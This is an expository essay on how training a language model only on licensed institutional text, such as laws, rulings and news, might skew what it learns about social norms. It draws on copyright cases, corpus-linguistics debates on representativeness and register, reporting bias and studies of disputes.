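# What a language model trained only on licensed institutional text would learn about norms and values

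## What licensed institutional text is, and what learning norms from it means

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a corpus, a very large body of existing writing. For most models, the bulk of the corpus comes from crawls of the open web, in which software visits pages and copies their contents. Such a *web-scale corpus* includes news and encyclopaedias as well as product reviews, fan fiction and arguments between strangers. Some developers now train only on text they have permission to use, most of which comes from governments, courts, libraries, universities and publishers.

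Training only on licensed institutional text eases a legal problem, but it may also change what the model learns about people. For example, a city publishes the hour at which loud music must stop at night and the fine for ignoring it, and a tribunal publishes its rulings on the worst noise disputes. Neither has much reason to record that most people on a street let a birthday party run until two, or that a text message to the neighbours beforehand usually keeps the peace. A model that learned only from the city and the tribunal might know the rule exactly but be badly wrong about how neighbours usually behave. Few studies have directly tested whether this happens or how severe the error is.

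Developers have partly legal and partly commercial reasons for using only permitted text. American copyright law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*, and most of the more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies depend on that defence, according to Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, an article from a rights holders' lobby. In June 2025 two district judges accepted the defence for training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but both rulings rested on the facts of their own cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). The judge in *Bartz* had treated Anthropic's store of pirated books as a separate matter, and Anthropic still paid to end the case; Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, puts the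 settlement at $1.5 billion. The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had trained a rival to Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database on 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes (editors' summaries of points of law), and the court found no fair use, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The judges also said that this was not a generative AI case, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning soon. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from a technology industry association, maintains that training is fair use and looks to the joined suits against OpenAI to resolve the matter. The question was still open on 5 November 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI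 Training*, but a developer with permission need not wait for the answer. Unlicensed text has also become harder to collect and share. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, give two reasons to build an openly licensed corpus, a sharp rise in websites blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023 and copyright takedowns of training datasets.

### How predicting text can teach norms

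Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest, the model works through the corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that does come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the same token would get a higher probability another time. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the algorithm tries to reduce

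$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

a sum that is small when the model gives high probability to the words the author in fact wrote. Modern corpora run to trillions of tokens.

The result is a *base model*, which continues the document it is given. Given the opening of a court ruling or an angry post about the upstairs neighbours, it writes more in the same style and tone. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it further on instructions paired with good answers, other examples of the behaviour they want, and feedback that scores its replies.

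The formula has no term for norms, but a model learns them because they help with prediction. Suppose a man in a story plays drums at one in the morning and then meets his neighbour on the stairs. An apology is a likely next line, and a model can only predict it well if something in its parameters reflects that drumming at that hour gives offence. Passing remarks ("they were at it until two again, as on every Saturday") show what people do. A thread in which one person advises calling the council, and another replies that it is only one night a year, shows what people argue over and the kinds of reasons each side gives.

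The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies *in the corpus*, which may differ from the frequencies in life. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70 of every 100 written accounts of a late party end in a formal complaint, while 95 of every 100 actual late parties end without one. Given the opening of such an account, the model minimizes its loss by assigning a complaint a probability of 0.7. It can do better on questions about real parties only if the corpus also contains other evidence, such as a survey of residents or someone's remark that nobody on their street ever complains.

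Post-training can also change what an assistant says about noise without any change to the pretraining corpus. A finished assistant's answer reflects both stages, so on its own it is weak evidence about either.

### Permission and authorship are separate restrictions

*Licensed text* is text that a developer uses with permission, through an open licence or a contract. The term here also covers public-domain text, which needs no permission. Kandpal and colleagues count a licence as open only if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, which excludes licences that forbid commercial use. *Institutional text* is text that people write or edit under an organisation's rules and that the organisation publishes in its own name or through its own channels. It includes laws, rulings, minutes, journal articles, news and publishers' books.

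Licensed text and institutional text are easy to confuse because they overlap a good deal in practice. Text that US federal employees write for their jobs is in the public domain from the start. Many research papers carry open licences because of open access mandates. A news publisher can license a whole archive in one contract. The author of a forum comment usually owns a copyright too, but a developer cannot write to ten million such authors, and only the platform can offer their comments in bulk. The overlap grows as developers apply stricter tests for permission. Kandpal and colleagues note that KL3M, another pretraining corpus, consists almost entirely of government documents because its makers reject the share-alike licence that Wikipedia uses.

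All four combinations exist all the same:

| | Institutional | Not institutional |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | Hansard, the official record of debates in the UK Parliament | Public chat logs of the Ubuntu software community |
| Not licensed | News articles that developers crawled without permission | Comments scraped from Hacker News, a discussion site |

Publishers continue to object to the unlicensed use of news. In TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), Rien van Beemen, chair of the Dutch news publishers' association, complains that large technology companies trained on articles without permission or payment. The association's members were then licensing their archives to GPT-NL, a Dutch model whose developers use only legally obtained data. The same article can therefore be unlicensed text for one developer and licensed text for another, but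 a model could learn the same things from it either way. Licensing affects what a model learns only by determining which texts enter the corpus and in what proportions.

A licensing contract can cover a great deal of unofficial talk, such as the pseudonymous discussions on Reddit. In its 2024 draft prospectus, Reddit counted over one billion posts and 16 billion comments up to the end of 2023, and called this content a foundational part of how many leading language models had been trained. By then the company had signed data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*, which also cites a Reuters report of a contract with Google at $60 million a year. A developer with such a contract can train on arguments about noisy neighbours and truthfully say it has permission, but that permission comes from the company, and the people who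 wrote the comments did not negotiate it. Open licences have a milder version of the same problem, since an author who chose one years ago may never have thought about language models.

The supply is also less secure than it looks. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI侵蚀流量* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit was weighing whether to renew its Google contract. International Business Times went further with the headline *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026). Reddit's shares then had their worst fall ever after it reported results without announcing any new licensing agreements, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026, everything it earned outside advertising, licensing included, came to $48 million out of $895 million,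 according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. The company has also decided to test a login-only mode, partly to keep AI companies from scraping its pages, according to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*. A developer who depends on contracts for everyday speech may lose access to new speech when a contract comes up for renewal. Statutes and parliamentary debates carry no such risk, which is one more reason a permitted corpus tends to drift towards official writing.

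The boundary between institutional and non-institutional text is not sharp. It makes sense to class Reddit as non-institutional, because no editor commissions a comment or approves its wording before it appears, and Reddit does not publish it as its own view. Reddit does have some institutional features, since its communities set their own rules and volunteer moderators enforce them under a site-wide policy. Hansard is the opposite borderline case, because an institution produces it but it records people speaking, often in open disagreement.

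### Norms, and what it takes to have learned one

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that two meanings of "norm" should be kept separate. A *descriptive norm* is what most people do, and an *injunctive norm* is what most people approve or disapprove of. On one street, the descriptive norm might be that Saturday parties end around one, and the injunctive norm that they should end by midnight. The city's eleven o'clock noise limit is a formal rule, which is strictly neither kind of norm. Such a rule may match what residents approve of, or may remain in force after the people who wanted it are gone, so someone who reads only the rule has to guess at both norms.

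Cialdini and colleagues studied littering, which many people do although most condemn it. In a hospital parking garage, they left a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car and watched from hiding what 139 returning visitors did with it. Some visitors returned to a floor that the researchers had covered in litter, others to one they had swept. On the littered floor 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean floor. General disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, but the evidence of what other people did there differed. The gap was wider when an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front of the visitors, which drew their eyes to the floor. In that case, 54% littered on the littered floor and 6% on the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% when the accomplice simply walked past.

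A second experiment, on a path in an amusement park, varied the number of handbills already on the ground. Littering reached about 40% on the dirtiest paths. When a single handbill lay on an otherwise clean path, 10% of people littered, compared with 18% when there were none, but this drop was not statistically significant and may not be real. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, gives further reason for doubt. It describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings still affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to break the norm.

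These are findings about people, and there is no guarantee that a language model behaves in the same way. They do make "has the model learned the norm?" look like too loose a question. At least three different abilities could count as having learned that loud music at midnight is a bad idea:

- *Knowing* the norm, in a thin and testable sense, means that the model's predictions depend on it. "The neighbours complained" gets a higher probability after a party that ends at three in the morning than after one that ends at nine in the evening.
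- *Stating* the norm means giving it as an answer. Somebody asks whether it is all right to play loud music at midnight in a block of flats, and the model says no, or says that it depends on the neighbours.
- *Acting on* the norm means that it shapes other work. Somebody asks for a plan for a birthday party in a flat, with no mention of noise, and the plan has the music stop at eleven or includes a note to the people downstairs.

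A base model can have learned a norm without having a settled way of stating it, because it continues whichever voice the prompt sets up, such as a noise inspector's or that of a teenager with new speakers. After post-training, an assistant can recite the city's rule and still predict poorly what actual neighbours put up with. A model that states the rule correctly might also, as an agent booking builders, schedule drilling for six in the morning because nothing in the task mentioned noise. The garage experiment is only a human parallel to this last case.

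The distinction affects how much a test can prove. A survey question measures the answers a model gives when asked about norms. Comparing the probabilities it gives to two endings of a story comes closer to measuring what it has learned about them. Neither test shows much about what it would do with a real task.

### Three narrower questions

The question of what a restricted corpus teaches about norms is too broad for any single study. It is more tractable when split into three questions about the text itself. Researchers can answer each one for a licensed corpus and a web-scale corpus, then compare the answers with how models trained on each corpus behave.

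*Which values does the text state?* A noise ordinance and the rulings under it state some values openly, such as rest, public order and fair warning before a fine. They are less likely to include praise for hospitality or the pleasure of a loud party. A count of stated values is mostly evidence about injunctive norms, and it requires checking whose approval the values reflect, since a council and the residents of a street can approve of different things.

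Licensed institutional text can mention dissent often and still be a poor source on it. Dissent here means disagreement with a rule or with the prevailing view. A tribunal may write that the tenant considered the eleven o'clock limit unreasonable, while the tenant may have said so online in capital letters, with forty neighbours agreeing underneath. A model can learn little from the ruling about how strongly people feel, what reasons they give each other, or how many are on the tenant's side.

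*How much ordinary speech does the corpus contain?* This is partly a matter of *register*, a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation or legal writing. When conversation is scarce, a model's learning of descriptive norms probably suffers most, because what people usually do tends to come up in passing, as in a complaint about last Saturday, and is seldom the subject of a document. A word count cannot show how much conversation a model needs to learn these norms.

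A corpus can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A century of parliamentary debate, for example, contains many stated values and a great deal of open disagreement, but almost no everyday conversation between neighbours.

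## Corpus linguistics on representativeness and register

Corpus linguists study language through large collections of text, and they debated how much conversation a corpus should include decades before anyone trained a large language model on one. They call a corpus *representative* to the extent that it reflects the range and proportions of the language its makers want it to stand for. Much of the difficulty is deciding what that language is.

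The first computer corpora left out speech. The Brown corpus sampled American English printed in 1961, in 500 extracts of about 2,000 words each, and the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen (LOB) corpus did the same for British English. In Váradi's breakdown in *Corpus Linguistics*, 198 of Brown's 500 extracts come from the press, scientific journals, and a category of government documents and similar reports, another 117 are fiction, and none is a conversation or a private letter.

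This was a reasonable choice by the standard Biber set in *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993). Biber argued that sample size matters less than a clear definition of the *target population*, the full body of texts that the sample should represent. The compilers of Brown and LOB defined theirs as everything published in English in one country in one year, and they had lists to draw from, such as library holdings and a national bibliography. No such list exists for conversations. Biber criticized compilers who gather texts without ever defining a population, because nobody can then tell how good the sample is.

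A corpus of licensed institutional text could therefore be an excellent sample of such text, but it is a poor sample for someone using a model trained on it to learn how people behave in everyday life.

*Corpora and Representativeness* (2019) observes that research which explains language through its use relies on a representative corpus, although linguists construct representativeness through their choices. Linguists can partly correct for a poor sample because they also talk to their neighbours and can notice when the corpus lacks something. A base model cannot do this because it has no experience beyond the corpus.

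### Text that people produce and text that they receive

In *Corpus design criteria* (1992), reprinted in part in the textbook unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*, Atkins, Clear and Ostler asked whether a general corpus should sample what people say and write (*production*) or what they hear and read (*reception*). Sampling by reception gives enormous weight to the few writers and broadcasters who reach a mass audience, while sampling by production gives weight to the many people whose words reach only a few others. Atkins, Clear and Ostler thought most linguists would refuse to treat tabloid newspapers, however widely read, as evidence of how any individual reader speaks or writes. They also noted that many people rarely write anything long.

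They thought private conversation deserves a large place whether language is measured by reception or by production. Measuring by production also favors including letters and other informal messages. They did not think anyone could collect a representative sample of everything a community produces. They advised weighing both measures while making every effort to represent production, because widely received texts are easier to get.

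Institutional text has few producers. A newspaper report on a noise dispute may reach a hundred thousand readers, and a tribunal's ruling on the same dispute perhaps thirty. Neighbours talking on the stairs reach one person at a time, but there are vastly more such conversations. What people say and write seems a better guide to descriptive norms than what they hear and read, since remarks about what usually happens come from the people it happens to. The case for using what people hear and read is stronger for injunctive norms, if people learn partly from the news what others condemn.

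Pretraining follows neither measure. Each token counts once per pass, however many people read it, so a council's unread 300-page annual report carries more weight than a short article that the whole city discussed. Copies of the article on other sites would give it more weight, but developers routinely remove duplicates.

Atkins, Clear and Ostler also distinguished two kinds of criteria for choosing texts. *External criteria* concern a text's circumstances, such as who wrote it and for whom, and a compiler can usually apply them without reading the text. *Internal criteria* concern its language, such as whether the wording is formal. A guide to corpus building from the AHDS, a British data service for the arts and humanities, advises compilers to choose texts only by external criteria, specifically by their function in their community. If a compiler picks texts because they contain many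 proper nouns, a later finding that the corpus is full of proper nouns only reflects how the texts were chosen.

A licence is a strange external criterion by this advice, because it concerns who may copy a text and has little to do with the text's function. Quality filters are programs that keep documents resembling text assumed to be good, so they are internal criteria. They can reflect social preferences as well as linguistic ones (one filter favoured American school newspapers from richer areas). A developer who applies both criteria selects for permission and polish, but not for conversation.

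### Range against proportion

Biber defined representativeness as the extent to which a sample includes the full range of variability in a population. That range covers both the kinds of text and the distribution of linguistic features within and across them. He preferred *stratified sampling*, in which the researcher first lists the categories, decides how much of each to include, and then chooses texts at random within each category. Choosing at random from one undivided pool could easily miss rare kinds of text.

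Váradi objected that this changes the meaning of "representative". For a statistician, a representative sample keeps the proportions of the population. Nine of Brown's 500 extracts are humour, so the corpus is representative in that sense only if humour made up 1.8% of everything Americans wrote that year. Nobody could know this without examining a representative sample, which is what the compiler is trying to build.

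One way around this problem is to sample people, because a census records the proportions of ages, sexes and classes. The British National Corpus (BNC), a collection of 100 million words completed in 1994, did this for part of its spoken material. Váradi reports that 124 adults, recruited to balance sex, age and social class as far as practical, recorded their own conversations for up to a week. The result was about four million words. The compilers collected most of the other spoken material by setting, such as lectures and legal proceedings, because 124 people would encounter few of either in a week. Speech made up roughly 10% of the whole corpus, a share the BNC guide attributes to time and budget.

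Everyday conversation makes up about 4% of the British National Corpus (BNC), which many linguists regard as a model of balance. Biber remarked that nobody needs a corpus to learn that 90% of the texts in a language resemble each other because they are all conversations, and that the interest lies in the remaining 10%. The 90% looks like a round number chosen for the argument, and it is a share of texts, while the 4% is a share of words. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show how far the BNC departs from the proportions in which people produce language.

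Biber defended such departures by arguing that books, newspapers and broadcasts have influence far out of proportion to their numbers. Váradi replied that Biber offered no way to measure influence or cultural importance, and that compilers who rely on these criteria let in subjective judgement, even if they sample carefully at random within each category.

Biber's approach makes sense for writing a grammar, since a linguist may learn little from the hundredth conversation that was not in the first ten. It would work badly for estimating how often neighbours complain about parties, which depends on frequencies. Váradi's objection therefore applies more strongly to a model that learns norms than to the linguists he was addressing, because training fits the model's probabilities to the proportions in its corpus.

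Leech offered a way to compare corpora without settling the dispute. In the subtitle of *New resources, or just better old ones?*, Leech (2007) called representativeness a "Holy Grail". In a later interview, *Principles and applications of Corpus Linguistics*, he suggested the word "representativity" because it better suits a scale on which one corpus can be more representative than another. A licensed corpus and a web-scale corpus can both be far from representative of ordinary usage, but we can still ask which is more representative, and for which kinds of language.

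### How much talk large corpora contain

When linguists began to use the web as a corpus, the old standard looked even harder to meet. In their 2003 introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Kilgarriff and Grefenstette argued that the web represents only itself, but that other corpora don't represent anything else in a well-understood sense either. They preferred to call any collection of texts a corpus if somebody uses it to study language, and to ask separately whether it suits a given task.

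Egbert, Biber and Gray returned to the stricter standard in *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* (2022). They surveyed thirty corpora and found none whose documentation reported an empirical test of representativeness. They were especially critical of the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), which has about a billion words. In passages that COCA's creator, Davies (2023), quotes in his review of the book, they say the corpus has no unscripted conversation, emails, text messages or workplace talk. Almost all of it, they say, is edited writing or scripted speech by professionals, whereas most Americans never write or speak professionally.

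Davies replied that he had called COCA balanced across several genres but had never claimed that it represented all of American English. He added that its 127 million words of speech are indeed unscripted, although they come from national television and radio. He also objected to the idea that an empirical test counts only if a corpus's official documentation reports it. He argued that it is also evidence when COCA's figures agree with other corpora, surveys of native speakers and reaction times in word-recognition experiments. He asked where the list of missing registers should end, since people read more restaurant menus in a month than industry reports.

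Davies has a fair point about testing, since most measurements gain trust when independent sources agree. But agreement about vocabulary and grammar does not show whether talk-show guests discuss their neighbours as they would at home. The guests know that strangers are listening, and a producer chose the topic, so the criticism of COCA still holds for ordinary speech.

Web-scale corpora have more informal writing, but hardly any private talk. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses HPLT 2.0, a web collection with documents labelled by register using an automatic classifier. It reports that the English part has about 695 billion tokens of informational description, such as wikis, 404 billion of news and 314 billion from discussion forums. Text labelled as spoken, such as interviews and speeches, comes to 32 billion. Some documents have several labels and others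 have none, so the shares can only be estimated. If we add up the nine main labels and ignore overlaps, forums make up roughly 11% of the total and speech about 1%.

This affects what a comparison with licensed text can show. A developer who gives up the open web loses forum arguments, reviews and personal blogs, but little face-to-face conversation, because the open web contains almost none.

Linguists have some experience of building a corpus under a strict rule about permission. The makers of the American National Corpus planned 100 million words, modelled on the BNC, but accepted only text they could legally redistribute. Few publishers contributed, so they relied on government sites, openly licensed material and whatever else they could obtain. The second release had 22 million words. Half came from *Slate*, the *New York Times* and a set of biomedical papers, while letters made up 0.4%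 of the total.

Yet about 15% of that release was telephone or face-to-face conversation, a larger share than in the BNC, because researchers had already recorded thousands of phone calls for other purposes. Ordinary conversation can be collected with permission if somebody pays to record and transcribe it. But those recordings came to about three million words, far too few for a pretraining corpus, which runs to trillions of tokens.

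### Measuring the distance between registers

A varied institutional corpus might make up for some of what it lacks if institutional registers differed from one another as much as they differ from conversation. Biber's 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing* provides a way to check this, called *multidimensional analysis*, which measures how registers differ in grammar and vocabulary without the researcher deciding beforehand which differences matter.

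A program first counts many linguistic features in each text, such as contractions, second-person pronouns, verbs of thinking, nouns, prepositions and passives, and converts each count to a rate per thousand words. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then identifies which features rise and fall together across texts. For instance, texts with many contractions also tend to use "you" and verbs like "think" often, and to have fewer nouns and prepositions. Each such pattern is called a *dimension*, which the linguist names based on what its features have in common.

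Each text then gets a score on each dimension. To keep very common features from swamping rare ones, the analyst restates each rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all texts, written $z$. For text $t$, the score is

$$D(t) = \sum_{i \in A} z_i(t) - \sum_{j \in B} z_j(t),$$

where $A$ is the group of features at one end of the dimension and $B$ the group at the other. A register's score is the average over its texts.

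A toy version with invented figures has one feature in each group. Contractions average 15 per thousand words with a standard deviation of 20, and nouns average 180 with a standard deviation of 35. A chat between neighbours has 60 contractions and 130 nouns per thousand words, so its $z$ values are about 2.3 and −1.4. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 3.7. A noise ordinance with no contractions and 260 nouns scores −3.0. Real analyses use dozens of features, so no single feature determines the score.

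Biber's first dimension runs from *involved* language, in which people react to each other as they speak, to *informational* language, which packs a lot of content into carefully planned sentences. Other dimensions concern storytelling and an abstract, impersonal style with many passives. The four registers fall roughly as follows:

| Register | Involved or informational | Narrative | Abstract and impersonal |
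|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Far towards the involved end | Near the middle | Low |
| News reports | Informational | Near the middle | Near the middle |
| Academic prose | Informational | Low | High |
| Official documents | Furthest towards the informational end | Low | High |

News, academic prose and official documents differ on narrative and abstraction, but all three are towards the same end of the first dimension, far from conversation at the other end. Adding a university's journals to a city's records therefore widens a corpus's range of topics much more than its range on this dimension. Personal letters and fiction are closer to conversation, so adding them is more useful than their small share of most licensed corpora might suggest.

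These scores measure wording, and a formal sentence can still report a norm. For example, a sociologist might write that residents generally tolerate occasional late parties. But texts at the involved end contain many of the forms people use to react and give opinions ("I think", "you can't just"), so a corpus with few such texts probably also has few first-hand reactions to neighbours.

The averages can also hide a lopsided choice of texts within a register. Egbert, Biber and Gray compared the academic sections of COCA and the BNC and concluded that the BNC's was the better sample. They based this partly on counts of noun pairs such as "case study", which are typical of academic prose. Davies repeated the count and found the reverse, with about 35 pairs per thousand words in COCA and fewer than 24 in the BNC. The BNC's most frequent pairs included "gall bladder" and "bile acid", and many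 of its medical terms came from perhaps five to ten texts. A model's training text could misrepresent norms in a similar way if one tribunal with a large digital archive supplied most of the material on disputes between neighbours.

### Usage data and what people judge

The frequencies in a corpus might be a poor guide to people's judgements even if it had the right registers in the right proportions. Noam Chomsky raised an early version of this worry in 1962, in remarks that appear in *The state of the art in corpus linguistics*. He said that any natural corpus is skewed because it omits some sentences for being obvious and others for being false or impolite. He was arguing for using speakers' intuitions to study grammar, but the omissions also matter for norms. People seldom state what everyone around them takes for granted, and an editor may remove the impolite sentence that shows how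 angry somebody was.

American courts often read the words of a statute in their *ordinary meaning*, and some judges and scholars have proposed using corpora to find it. If a park bans vehicles, for example, one can search a corpus for "vehicle" and see whether people ever use the word for bicycles or aeroplanes. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia ran experiments to compare the answers this method gives with the answers people give.

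Tobia asked some participants, including judges, law students and laypeople, whether various things belonged to a category such as vehicles. Others decided the same cases from a dictionary definition or from examples of the word in use. They saw an invented word in place of "vehicle", so they had to rely on that material rather than what they already knew. If dictionaries and corpora reliably captured ordinary meaning, the groups should have given similar answers.

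Broad dictionary definitions often led people to count too many things as vehicles. Usage data drew them towards typical examples, such as cars, and often led them to exclude things that people using the ordinary word would accept. One mistake, which Tobia called the *nonappearance fallacy*, is to conclude that a use falls outside a word's meaning because it does not appear in a corpus. People may rarely call an aeroplane a vehicle, because they can just call it an aeroplane, but still agree that it is a vehicle.

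Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen, two leading advocates of corpus methods in law, responded in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021). They argued that the participants had not done corpus analysis as a trained analyst would, since they saw a limited selection of material and could not search for contexts similar to the statute's. They also questioned the standard of comparison. Asking in isolation whether an aeroplane is a vehicle is different from asking what "vehicles" means in a rule about a park, and survey answers can change with the wording of the question.

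The reply is a good defence of careful corpus work in court, where context does much to determine a word's meaning. It is a weaker defence of inferring that people reject a usage because it is rare, which is the inference that matters for models. A language model has one advantage over Tobia's participants, because it has processed a huge number of contexts for "vehicle" and "aeroplane" and can connect the two words even if they seldom appear together. But people's judgements affect its training only where they leave some trace in the text. How often people mention a quiet arrangement with a neighbour can likewise be a poor guide to how widely they approve of one.

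### A model as a mixture of registers

The effect of a missing register is easier to see in a simplified picture of how a base model continues a prompt. Imagine that the model first estimates which register the prompt belongs to, and then continues it as texts in that register would. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r), \qquad P(r \mid x) = \frac{w(r)\,P(x \mid r)}{\sum_s w(s)\,P(x \mid s)}.$$

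Here $w(r)$ is register $r$'s share of the corpus, and $P(x \mid r)$ is how likely the prompt is in that register. The second equation is Bayes' rule. A register gets a large weight if it is common in the corpus, if the prompt is typical of it, or both.

Suppose that forum text makes up 5% of a corpus, and that the prompt "so the guy upstairs had another party" is ten times likelier in forum text than in the rest. (All figures in this example are invented.) The weight of the forum register is then

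$$\frac{0.05 \times 10}{0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.34.$$

The weight of the forum register has risen from 5% to about 34%. Now suppose that 60% of forum posts that begin this way go on to say that nobody complained, compared with 10% of other texts with the same beginning. The model then gives that continuation a probability of about 27%. If the corpus had no forum text, the forum register would have a weight of zero and the probability would be 10%.

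A more distinctive prompt can make up for a small share, as the weights of the forum register show:

| Forum share of the corpus | Prompt 10 times likelier in forums | Prompt 1,000 times likelier in forums |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The scarcity of forum text therefore matters partly because it affects what the model writes by default. A user who writes like a forum member, or asks explicitly for a forum thread, can recover much of what the model learned from a small amount of such text. Even a small percentage may also be a lot of text, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, several times the size of the whole BNC. A specific norm, such as one about noise in blocks of flats, may still be hard to learn because very little of that text will concern it.

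In this picture, no prompt can bring back a register that is absent rather than just rare, because multiplying zero by any number leaves zero. This is a reason to include a little forum text or recorded conversation in a licensed corpus, even when it cannot come close to its real-life share. Biber's concern for range matters more here than Váradi's concern for proportion. Proportion matters more when a prompt is ambiguous, because the answer then depends heavily on the registers' shares.

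This picture is too simple, because registers shade into each other, as the overlapping labels in HPLT illustrate, and a model uses the same parameters for all of them. What it learns from one register can therefore improve its predictions in another. Leech's *Grammars of Spoken English* gives a reason to expect some of this. It argued that speech and writing draw on the same basic grammatical repertoire, however differently they use it, although many researchers had called for new categories to describe speech. A model trained only on edited prose has thus already encountered most of the constructions in a chat between neighbours. Myntti and colleagues found that a model trained on the full mix of registers beat every model trained on a single one, which is consistent with registers helping each other, although their benchmarks did not test norms.

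Institutional text also contains quoted and invented speech. Novels have dialogue, newspapers quote residents and tribunals quote witnesses. A model can learn from these what an angry neighbour sounds like, and so write something like a forum post without having read one. But novelists include quarrels that serve the plot, and tribunals hear from witnesses only after a dispute has become serious. The model may therefore reproduce the grammar and tone of everyday talk well but get the frequencies wrong. If asked for a forum thread about a late party, it might get the slang and bad temper right but have somebody call the council far too often.

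## What institutions write down about norms, dissent and daily life

When a model writes about a late party, it might have somebody call the council too often, because people write about the parties that end in a complaint and have little reason to write about the rest. How often people write about something can be very different from how often it happens, which Gordon and Van Durme called *reporting bias* in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013).

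Most of the counts come from about a trillion words of web text that Google collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times in it, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes. These measurements are crude, since people can mention breathing without the word "breathed", and the web discusses crashes from every year and country. Still, such errors seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for crashes.

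Gordon and Van Durme gave two main reasons for the bias. Speakers leave out what their listeners already know, and they pick topics that will interest them. A speaker might mention that a pencil is blue, but wouldn't mention that it is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) likewise found that writers are less likely to give an object's colour if it has only one typical colour. People may still report an expected fact if it is important, so a report on a forest fire lists the homes it destroyed even if everyone expected the losses. They also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, like a scratch on somebody's arm.

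Reporting bias affects the open web as well as institutional writing. Gordon and Van Durme also proposed that the bias varies by genre. This proposal is more relevant to comparing licensed text with web text, but they supported it only with examples, such as sports pages that over-report sport.

Text can imply norms that nobody states. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, if a tribunal's written decision notes that a tenant gave the neighbours no warning, a reader can infer that some warning was normal. The reader may not be able to tell whether most tenants warn their neighbours or the tribunal merely thinks they should.

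### Why official text over-records breaches and formal duties

Legislators seldom forbid what nobody does, so a noise ordinance is decent evidence that some residents were noisy and others objected, but not of how many. Because the ordinance also has to be enforceable, it covers only the part of good behaviour that an inspector can check, such as the hour or the decibel level. It leaves out a duty to be considerate, which an inspector would struggle to enforce.

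Rulings come from an even narrower selection of events. In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981), Richard Miller and Austin Sarat used a survey of American households to estimate how many serious grievances reach a court. Out of every 1,000 grievances, people pressed a claim in 718, met resistance in 449, hired a lawyer in 103 and filed suit in 50. Many of those suits would have settled without a ruling. So a corpus of rulings omits at least 95% of these grievances, as well as every occasion when nobody had a grievance.

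The missing cases can follow norms that differ from the law. Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, about damage by stray cattle, and reported the results in *Order without Law* (1991). Legal liability there depended on whether the land was "open" or "closed" range, but residents mostly ignored the distinction. They believed that a good neighbour controls his cattle regardless of the law. They put up with minor damage and used gossip against people who failed to control their animals.

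But Ellickson's book is itself institutional text, published by a university press. Institutions do record ordinary life when somebody pays to study it. The federal government's American Time Use Survey reports how long people sleep, cook and visit one another. A licensed corpus with plenty of social science could teach a model facts about daily life that forum members would never think to mention. The model would learn them mostly as findings and averages, and only for topics that somebody chose to study.

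News coverage also focuses on breaches of norms, because compliance is rarely newsworthy. It does at least include disagreement, though some people's views get more coverage than others'.

### Whose disagreement reaches the news

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range in mainstream government debate. Critics outside government get a hearing when officials disagree but largely disappear from the news when officials agree, even if much of the public shares the critics' view. Journalists need not intend this effect, and Bennett suggested that they can regard indexing as good democratic practice because voters elected the officials.

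Bennett tested the idea on *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The sample was all 1,860 news articles and 288 editorials and opinion pieces listed under Nicaragua in the newspaper's index from January 1983 to mid-October 1986. Two coders read the index's summaries and noted who expressed an opinion on the policy and which side they took. Of the 889 opinions in news articles, 604 came from the US government, including Congress, and 139 from Americans outside it. Many of those 139 came from candidates in the 1984 presidential primaries. Only 30 referred to opinion polls, although public opposition to the policy averaged almost 60% in the Harris poll.

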